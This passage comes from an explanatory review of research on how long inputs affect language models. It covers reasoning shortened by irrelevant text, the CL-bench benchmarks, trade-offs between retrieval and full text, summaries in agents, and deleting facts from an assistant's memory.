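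When a prompt contained two programming tasks, gpt-oss-120b solved 86% of those in second place but only 51% of those in first, compared with 89% of tasks given alone. The low score on first tasks needs a different explanation. Perhaps the model often left out the first program or gave it in a form that the grader didn't recognize.

### What the shorter reasoning leaves out

To find out which part of the reasoning disappears, the researchers recorded when a model first wrote down a possible answer to problems from MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems. Given the problem alone, Qwen3.5-27B reached its first answer after an average of 574 tokens and then continued for about 4,100 more. When the problem came after Shakespeare, it reached its first answer after 516 tokens and continued for about 2,000. Nearly all of the lost reasoning therefore came after the first answer.

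The shorter reasoning contained less double-checking and fewer expressions of doubt. In one problem, a model was counting the divisors of 196 and had already found, by more than one method, that there were nine. Without added text, it started another check, but when it continued the same reasoning with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, it gave its answer.

The researchers repeated this on a larger scale, taking reasoning that was almost finished and having the model continue it in different settings. These are the percentages of cases in which the model finished, for reasoning it had originally written with the problem alone:

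| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | After a conversation | After a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12.2 | 14.8 | 18.8 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35.0 | 35.5 | 56.8 | 60.7 |

The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the differences come from the surrounding text. A conversation made both models much more likely to finish. Text from Shakespeare had a small effect on Qwen and almost none on Gemma, so this experiment better explains why reasoning is shorter after conversations than why it is shorter after long irrelevant text.

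Adding irrelevant text also made a model more confident in its own work. When Qwen3-32B judged nearly finished solutions, it gave the top confidence rating to 62.0% of them with the problem alone and to 90.4% of the same solutions when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare were added. This would fit the other results, since a more confident model has less reason to check its work, but the researchers haven't traced the effect to anything inside the model.

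### Whether shorter reasoning causes the errors

If models make more mistakes because they stop checking too early, making them check again should restore their accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues took the reasoning that models had written after Shakespeare and added the line "Wait, let's check everything again." The model then continued, either with Shakespeare still in the prompt or with the plays removed:

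| Model | After Shakespeare (%) | Checked again, Shakespeare kept (%) | Checked again, Shakespeare removed (%) | Problem alone from the start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 74.5 |

Gemma recovered most of its loss, but only when the plays were removed. Qwen recovered less than a quarter of its loss with or without them. IMOAnswerBench has 400 problems, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. Still, Gemma's result suggests that the added text makes the model check less and makes its checks less effective.

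Asking for more effort didn't prevent the shortening. When the prompt demanded the maximum possible effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote 14% more tokens both with and without Shakespeare, so its reasoning after Shakespeare was still about half as long. Its accuracy after Shakespeare fell slightly, from 64.0% to 61.8%. Qwen wrote slightly less after Shakespeare with this prompt than with the ordinary one, but its accuracy rose from 67.8% to 70.5%.

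The researchers also trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text added. This kept its reasoning almost equally long with and without such text, but didn't remove the loss of accuracy. These are its results on MATH-500:

| Model and setting | Correct (%) | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original, problem alone | 94.5 | 2,671 |
| Original, 32K tokens of Shakespeare | 91.4 | 1,908 |
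| Original, 32K tokens of conversation | 89.1 | 1,611 |
| Retrained, problem alone | 96.1 | 2,869 |
| Retrained, 32K tokens of Shakespeare | 93.8 | 2,806 |
| Retrained, 32K tokens of conversation | 89.8 | 2,606 |

After a long conversation, the retrained model lost 6.3 points and the original lost 5.4, although the retrained model's reasoning was only 9% shorter. This is the best evidence that shorter reasoning isn't the only cause of the loss. But all the scores match fractions of 128, so the test probably used only 128 problems, in which case the two losses differ by a single problem. The retrained model may also have learned to write more without checking any better.

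Other studies show that a model can reason much less and remain accurate. In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that adding the question "1+1=?" cut two small models' reasoning about the main problem by 43% and 49%. Adding a plain statement instead cut it by only 15% and 8.5%, so the extra words alone don't explain the question's effect. They then trained three models on short reasoning that had led to correct answers. The models wrote 34% to 49% fewer tokens on single problems, and none lost more than 0.6 points of average accuracy. Because the training left out short reasoning that had failed, the models may have learned which steps they could safely skip.

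In *Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025), putting up to 15 questions in one prompt even seemed to help. Average reasoning per question fell from 2,950 to 710 tokens in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, while accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. A model given a single question sometimes kept rechecking a correct answer until it ran out of tokens, which counted as an error. Each prompt contained questions from one benchmark, so earlier questions could also have helped with later ones. The questions were mostly easier than olympiad problems, which may be why these models could check less without losing accuracy.

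*VERS* (2026), which introduces a way to shorten reasoning by adjusting a model's internal activity, tested whether further reasoning helps once a model's answer has settled. Ending the reasoning at that point lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 49.4%, and by 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong, since the model could no longer correct it. But most of the further reasoning was unnecessary, because accuracy was still 53.0% when the new method cut that reasoning from 2,388 tokens to 588.

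Longer reasoning can also be less accurate. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that when a model answers the same question several times, its shorter reasoning tends to be more accurate. One likely reason is that a model writes more when it takes a wrong approach and has to start again. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning made most models worse at simple counting tasks with distracting information, because they tried to use all of it.

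Distractors that resemble the question can do far more harm than irrelevant text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that require combining several documents. Its score fell from 84% to 81% with a random document added and to 33% with a text written to resemble the question. Across their tests with distractors, accuracy declined as models reasoned for longer. Extra reasoning may therefore help a model that has stopped too early, but it can lower the accuracy of one that has been misled.

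Some of the errors that Rodionov and colleagues observed probably occur because the model stops reasoning too early, especially on hard problems where the first answer is often wrong. Stopping early can't explain the losses that remained when the reasoning was nearly as long as before, or those that Du and colleagues found on MMLU without any written reasoning.

### CL-bench

A model can safely ignore Shakespeare's plays when solving an olympiad problem, but in the benchmark CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it has to learn something from the input. Experts prepared 500 texts with information that models are unlikely to know, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and wrote 1,899 tasks about them. GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of the tasks without the texts. With the texts, it solved 23.7%, the best result among ten models.

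Most models solved about 25% to 35% of the tasks with texts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% with texts of more than 32,000. Solve rates fell as texts got longer, whether models reasoned a lot or a little. More reasoning often made little difference with the shortest texts but helped more models with longer ones. GPT-5.2, for example, gained almost nothing from more reasoning or did worse on several kinds of task.

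The scoring makes small weaknesses look large, because a task has 16.6 requirements on average and an answer counts only if it meets every one. If a task had 16 independent requirements, a drop from 92% to 88% in the chance of meeting each one would halve the solve rate, from 26% to 13%.

CL-bench's long texts come with different tasks from its short ones, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of length. In the hardest category, models must discover patterns in data or work within a simulation, and the inputs average 16,700 tokens. Tasks about specialist knowledge are easier, and their inputs average 8,300 tokens. The long texts probably include more of the hard tasks, which would lower the scores even if length did no harm. This could also be why reasoning helped more with long texts, since harder tasks may benefit more from it.

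### CL-bench Life

Two months after CL-bench, much of the same team published *CL-bench Life* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which uses everyday material such as group chats, personal notes, bank statements and fitness logs. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of its 405 tasks. As in CL-bench, a task counts as solved only if the model meets every requirement. This lowers the score, since GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the requirements in about 77% of the tasks.

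When models reasoned before answering, their solve rates didn't fall consistently as inputs grew. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus did best on the longest inputs, those of more than 32,000 tokens, where GPT-5.4 solved 23.1% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on medium-length inputs but recovered on the longest. Without reasoning, several models got worse as inputs grew. The researchers conclude that "input length alone does not determine task difficulty."

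The results support that conclusion, but they don't show that length is harmless. The chats and notes contain at most about 35,000 tokens, while the logs and other activity records average 32,500 and reach 170,800, so the longest inputs are almost all activity records. The difficulty of tasks about these records varies greatly. GPT-5.4 solved 30.4% of the tasks about game logs but only 10.4% of those about fitness and other self-tracking data. If the longest records are mostly game logs, their easier tasks could hide any harm done by length.

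The types of material may also explain why the decline appeared mainly without reasoning. Reasoning improved results most on activity records, which make up nearly all of the longest inputs, so it would raise scores on those inputs even if length had no effect. A matched test would keep the same group chat and task but add unrelated chats to make the input much longer. Running it with and without reasoning would show whether reasoning reduces the harm from the added text.

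## Retrieved passages and summaries in place of the full text

When Chroma shortened its chat histories, it knew which parts contained the answers and kept only those. With real inputs, the location of the answer usually isn't known in advance, so a search program or summarizing model may remove the evidence by mistake.

### When selecting text pays off

Suppose a selection step keeps all the evidence for a share r of the questions. Let a_s be the model's accuracy on the shortened input when the evidence is still there, a_0 its accuracy when the evidence is gone, and a_f its accuracy with the full input. With shortening, the model's average accuracy is:

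r × a_s + (1 − r) × a_0

Shortening wins if this is higher than a_f, which is the case when:

r > (a_f − a_0) / (a_s − a_0)

Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right with a short input that contains the evidence, 80% with the full text and 20% without the evidence. The break-even value of r, the share of questions for which the selection step keeps the evidence, is then 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. If selection loses the evidence for one question in five, average accuracy is 76%, so the user would do better to supply the full text.

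The better a model handles long inputs, the harder it is for selection to improve its answers. If the same model got 88% right with the full input, r would have to exceed 0.97. If it were equally accurate with the full and short inputs, no selection step could raise its accuracy, though shortening might still save money. The same condition applies to Du and colleagues' recite-then-answer method, in which the model itself does the selecting.

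A high r is harder to reach when a question needs several passages. If a question needs four passages and a search program finds each one 95% of the time, with independent misses, it finds all four only 81% of the time.

*VELD-QA* (2026), a collection of questions about visual evidence in long documents, tested models with either exactly the right pages or the three pages that a search program had ranked highest. Compared with their scores on the right pages alone, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower when the three pages included all the right ones, but 35 to 39 points lower when a right page was missing.

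If the typical losses are 3 and 37 points, selection loses 3r + 37(1 − r) points on average. If the model would lose 5 points when given the whole document, selection loses fewer points only when r exceeds about 0.94. If it would lose 10 points with the whole document, r needs to exceed only about 0.79.

Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 25.9 and 19.9 points even when the three retrieved pages included all the right ones. In 87% of the errors they made in these cases, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Better search would help these models little, since one or two extra pages were enough to cause errors.

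Models sometimes answer more accurately with the full text than with retrieved passages. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) compared the two approaches on 324 matched pairs of answers to questions about manuals. Models answered 73.1% correctly with the full text and 65.4% with passages that a search program had chosen by meaning. In 52 pairs, only the answer based on the full text was correct, compared with 27 where only the answer based on selected passages was, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. However, a language model graded the answers, and it sometimes marked a reply wrong for correctly stating that the documents didn't contain the answer.

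### How many passages to retrieve

Developers call the combination of document retrieval and a language model retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They have to choose how many passages the search program passes on. More passages raise r, because the right one is more likely to be among them, but they lower a_s, because the model has more wrong ones to deal with. With invented numbers and an a_0 of 0.20, the result might look like this:

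| Passages | r | a_s | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) found this rise and fall in four models of the time. To look for the cause, the researchers combined one passage that contained the answer with growing numbers of passages that didn't. Of the passages without the answer, those that a search program ranked highly generally lowered accuracy, while randomly chosen ones did little harm. The better the search program, the more harmful its wrong passages were. A better search program therefore raises r, but may also lower a_s for the same number of passages.

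The length of each passage matters too. In *LongRAG* (2024), retrieving 200 short passages totaling about 40,000 tokens gave a recall of 91%, but the model's answers got much worse. When the researchers retrieved one to eight much longer units instead, recall and answer quality both improved or leveled off. This agrees with Bianchi and colleagues, who found that models locate evidence more easily when it comes with supporting material.

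These studies changed the amount of text along with the number of distractors. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept the amount fixed in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They gave two small models 20 snippets of 50 words each, one of which contained the answer. Phi-2 got 52.5% of the answers exactly right with that snippet alone and 24.5% with 19 highly ranked distractors added. When they replaced 15 of the 19 distractors with snippets from far down the ranking, the score rose to 30.5%.

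So at least 6 of the 28 lost points came from how closely the distractors matched the question. The remaining 22 could have come from the four strong distractors still present, the number of snippets or the added length. The other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained 4.5 points, which could be chance, although its replies contained the right answer 9 points more often. With 80-word snippets, its exact-match score didn't improve.

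Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, repeated earlier tests of passage order and input size with contemporary models. They first worked out how many test questions are needed for stable results by drawing many subsets of different sizes. They found that a small set of questions could hide or exaggerate an effect of passage order.

Chance alone can make one passage order look better than another in a small test. Suppose a tester tries two orders on 50 questions, and they lead to different results on 10 of them, purely by chance. The typical difference between the two scores is then √10, or about 3 questions, which is 6 percentage points. With 1,000 questions and 200 such disagreements, the typical difference would be √200, or about 14 questions, which is 1.4 points. A 6-point advantage in the small test would look important but would probably disappear in the larger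 one.

Gabín and colleagues then let a search program choose the passages, without guaranteeing that the right ones were included. The effects of passage order and input size depended strongly on search quality and on the model, and conclusions from the idealized tests did not always carry over. The researchers also re-examined a recent industry study and traced discrepancies to its narrow range of questions and its use of language models as judges.

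The break-even condition suggests why idealized tests tend to lead developers to use too few passages. In these tests, the experimenter guarantees that the evidence is present, so r is 1 from the start and additional passages can only distract the model. With a real search program, the evidence may still be missing, and the next passage may contain it.

A good passage order also helps less when the passages come from real search. According to *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), arranging passages to suit a model's preferred positions worked no better than a random order. The highest-ranked passages include the strongest distractors, so moving them to those positions moves the distractors there too.

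### NVIDIA's case against long inputs

In the tests so far, a program searched once and the model could use only what that search returned. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) let the model search repeatedly and summarize its own work. They conclude that long inputs are unnecessary even for the tasks that people use to justify them.

People use retrieved passages or summaries in place of the full text mainly to cut costs. Generating a token takes more computation and memory when more text precedes it. Serving three open models on rented H100 chips cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token with a 256K-token window as with a 16K-token window.

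One way to handle long documents is keyword search. The model gets the question and a list of files, but not their contents. It searches the files with ordinary text commands, then reads at most 8,000 characters at a time around the matches. If a search fails, the model can try synonyms. For example, to translate a sentence from Kalamang using a million-character grammar, the model searched for a word from the sentence and read 36 lines around one occurrence.

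For long jobs, such as fixing a bug in a large program, periodic summaries replaced the full history. The model works in steps, and each command and its result add to the history. When the history reaches a threshold, for example 12K tokens of a 16K limit, the model writes a summary. A new conversation then starts with only the original task and the summary. The best summaries repeated the task almost word for word, stated what the model was doing and planned to do next, and listed the facts it would need for the remaining work, rather than retelling what had happened.

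Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 benchmarks, seven of them with long documents. These are the scores on those seven, where the searching model had a limit of 16K tokens, or 48K in the needle test:

| Benchmark | Opus, baseline | Opus, search | GPT, baseline | GPT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| Loong | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
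| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle test | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER (256K and 500K) | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Search matched or beat the baseline almost everywhere, often by a wide margin. But the margins probably overstate the benefit of reading less.

Opus 4.5's low baseline scores are partly due to its context window of 200,000 tokens. The needle test used documents of up to about 500,000 tokens, and BABILong went up to a million, so the longest texts couldn't fit in full. That explanation doesn't work for GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a window of more than a million tokens. Its 65.5% on RULER is surprisingly low, given how well it did on OpenAI-MRCR with inputs of similar length.

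The models also wrote many more tokens when they searched. On Loong, which asks about sets of financial reports, legal cases or research papers, Opus wrote about 200 tokens per question in the baseline and about 4,200 when it searched. GPT-5.6 Sol went from fewer than 100 to about 8,600. Some of the improvement could therefore come from longer reasoning, which a model can also do when given the full text.

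On LongBench v2, Opus wrote about the same amount and was about as accurate in both setups. But the baseline may not have included the full texts, because it used only about 35,000 new input tokens per question, and the benchmark's texts run from 8,000 to 2 million words. The seven benchmarks are good evidence that a model can answer such questions without taking in the whole text at once, but weaker evidence that the whole text made the answers worse.

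### Where the summaries fell short

The other six benchmarks tested summaries on long jobs, with limits from 8K to 48K tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points, and each model lost more than 2 points in at most 5 of its 22 settings. When the models summarized after every action, Opus still fixed about 70% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, as it had with the full history, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4%.

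However, many of these jobs were not very long. With the full history, the median bug fix took 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the loosest limit, the median run never needed a summary, so similar scores are unsurprising. The tighter limits are a better test, and a few runs at those limits needed dozens of summaries, but the averages mostly reflect jobs that needed only a few.

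The clearest losses were on FRAMES, where a model has to combine facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. Both models did worse at every limit, Opus by 1.3 to 3.7 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.5 to 3.3. Summarizing means choosing which details to keep before it is clear which will matter, and that is hard when the meaning of one article depends on another that the model hasn't opened yet.

All five open models that the researchers tested did worse on SWE-bench Verified with the 16K limit than with the full history. Four lost between 3.6 and 13.4 points. The fifth, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between summaries.

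The savings also depend on the prices assumed. For these long jobs, the paper estimates that summaries made GPT-5.6 Sol 2.4 to 5.0 times cheaper. Based on the measurements with open models, this estimate assumes that a provider would charge a fifth of today's price for work in a 16K window. At the prices OpenAI actually charged, GPT-5.6 Sol cost more with summaries in 21 of 22 settings, because writing a summary takes extra output and the model can reuse less of its already processed input after a restart. Providers charge a tenth of the normal rate for reused input. Opus was cheaper with summaries in most settings.

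Search usually saved money on long documents, even at actual prices. On Loong, it cut the cost from about $1,370 to $500 for Opus and from $1,090 to $420 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Belcak and colleagues themselves describe a task on which summaries are bound to fail. A model tosses a coin repeatedly, and someone later asks for the result of a particular toss. A summary of fixed size can't hold an unlimited series of random results, so the model eventually has to drop some. The researchers propose saving the full history in a file that the model can search. The summary then only has to indicate what the model can look up, and the model can recover from mistakes in it.

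### Deleting facts from a model's memory

Many assistants store facts about a user between conversations, and some delete those that seem out of date. Searching again can fix a bad search but not a wrong deletion. Vinayaka (2026) measured the effects of wrong deletions in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*.

The test has 530 questions, each with 9 to 11 remembered statements. For example, the user says in January "I live in Boston" and in February "I moved to Austin", and the question is where the user lives. Every statement has a label, such as current, superseded or expired. One version of the input contains all the statements without labels, and another leaves out the statements labeled superseded or expired.

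With correct labels, deletion raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 60.0% to 77.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 55.8% to 76.0% and a larger Claude Sonnet model's from 58.3% to 81.7%. All the inputs were very short, so the gains came from removing contradictions, not from reducing length.

Vinayaka then replaced growing shares of the labels with wrong ones, on a subset of 204 questions. At the highest error rate, the labels lowered scores by about 18 points for each of the three models instead of raising them. The labels helped only when more than 76% of them were correct for GPT-4o-mini, 67% for Haiku and 69% for Sonnet.

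A second run with GPT-4o-mini added a third version, which keeps all the statements and shows their labels. These are the changes in percentage points, compared with keeping everything unlabeled:

| Correct labels (%) | Needed fact deleted (% of cases) | Deleting | Keeping and labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.0 | 0.0 | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| 89.4 | 5.4 | +10.8 | +9.3 |
| 83.2 | 9.3 | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 73.7 | 16.7 | +1.5 | −2.0 |
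| 61.2 | 25.5 | −9.8 | −11.8 |
| 54.7 | 27.9 | −12.3 | −11.8 |

Deleting statements no longer helped once it removed the needed fact in about 18% of cases (r = 0.82). Labeling the statements instead of deleting them was no safer, because a wrong label steered the model away from the right fact even though it was still in the input.

These runs mix two kinds of error, since a wrong label can cause filtering to delete a current fact or keep a stale one. Vinayaka tested each kind separately with Haiku on 150 questions. At an error rate of 20%, filtering still gained 18.0 points when all the mistakes kept stale facts, but only 4.7 when they deleted current ones. At 40%, it gained 10.7 points in the first case and lost 3.3 in the second. At both rates, wrong deletions lowered the score by 13 to 14 points more than wrongly kept facts did.

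The number of wrong labels doesn't reliably predict how much they hurt performance. A simple program that sorted the statements by date got 81.2% of the labels right, but filtering by its labels didn't help GPT-4o-mini. In the second run, filtering had still produced a gain of about 7 points with a similar share of random errors. Vinayaka recommends deleting statements only after checking how often the process removes a fact that a question needs, using data like the user's own. Without that check, it is safer to keep every statement and add no labels.

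The evidence for this advice is limited. A program generated the statements from templates, and random label errors may differ from those a real system makes. When Vinayaka repeated the comparison on 100 questions from a published benchmark, deletion gained 3 points, which could be chance.

*StaleBench* (2026) gives a more realistic example of wrong deletion. For each new statement, a model looked at the five most similar stored facts and decided whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. It deleted 147 facts while processing 329 statements, including facts about people or things that the new statement wasn't about. For 13.3% of the facts, the later search returned no version at all. The cleanup kept out-of-date answers to 1.3%, as intended, but the overall score was 86.7%.

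Keeping outdated facts in the input can also reduce accuracy. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) replaced one unrelated statement in the input with an obsolete one, so the amount of text stayed about the same. The current fact was still in the input, and the prompt indicated which statement was newer. A Qwen2.5 model's correct answers fell from all 74 questions to 33. The newer Qwen3 fell less, from 100% to 87.8%.

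Conclusions that a model drew from an old fact can cause the same problem. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) corrected a fact in a model's memory but left in place a conclusion based on the old version, and the model answered 90.7% of the questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length worked almost as well, at 99.1%, so the harm came from the conclusion's content.

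The choice of which entries to delete can matter as much as the number deleted. *STRATA* (2026), which stores procedures that an agent has learned, did worse when it never deleted anything, because old entries took up places in the search results. The researchers also compared two deletion methods, both deleting 68 entries and keeping 201. The one that protected entries connecting different groups of similar procedures raised the success rate from 69.8% to 72.9% and reduced the share of deleted procedures that would have been useful later from 13.2% to 4.8%.

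### Tasks that need the whole text

For some tasks the evidence is spread over the entire text, so any selection loses part of it. If someone asks for the total of 1,000 purchases scattered through a company's records, a handful of retrieved passages won't contain enough of them to compute it. Even a search program that finds each purchase 99.99% of the time would miss at least one in about 10% of cases, assuming independent misses.

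The model may still not need the whole text in one input. To compute a total, for example, it can go through the records in pieces and add the partial totals. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives an early example from 2021, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had a window of only 2,048 tokens, to summarize sections of books and then summarize the summaries. A more recent method, Recursive Language Models, lets a model write code that calls the model repeatedly on small pieces of the input. It outperformed ordinary models on lookup and on tasks that combine information from the whole input, even when the input would have fit in the window.

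The models in Belcak and colleagues' tests could run text commands, and a short command can list the most common words in a file without the model reading it. That may be one reason the models scored about 96% on RULER, which includes two word-counting tasks. Running a command is a good way to get the answer, but it doesn't show how well the models read.

Some comparisons are harder to split up. To find the largest of 1,000 purchases, a model can keep the largest from each piece and compare those. But to find two clauses in a contract that contradict each other, it may have to see both at once, because nothing in either clause alone marks it as important. If the contract has 100 sections, there are 4,950 pairs to check. Summaries would reduce the number of pairs, but might leave out the detail that causes the contradiction.

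Similarity search can also fail when a question depends on linked facts. In its version of NoLiMa, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* hid two such facts in a text of a million characters and ranked every line by its similarity to the question. Retrieving both facts required the top 920 lines, so the shortened input was still about 217,000 characters, more than a fifth of the full text.

But answering a question that involves every document may not require their full text. *Leave No Document Behind* (2024) introduced Loong, a benchmark with questions designed so that each document in a set matters. For the financial questions, even 50 retrieved passages included something from every document at most 64% of the time. Yet on the same benchmark, the models in the NVIDIA test did better by searching than in the baseline. They knew which files existed and could search each in turn, whereas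 a single ranked list may be full of passages from one report.

Many-shot learning is different again, because no particular part of the input contains the answer. The model has to infer how to handle a new case from hundreds or thousands of solved examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) found that models often kept improving as the number of examples grew far beyond the usual handful. Choosing examples carefully can reduce how many a model needs, and *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) looks for ways to do so with little computation. The break-even condition doesn't apply directly, since removing an example makes the model slightly worse instead of leaving it without the evidence. A developer would have to measure accuracy with different numbers of examples and stop adding them when the improvement no longer justifies the extra computation.
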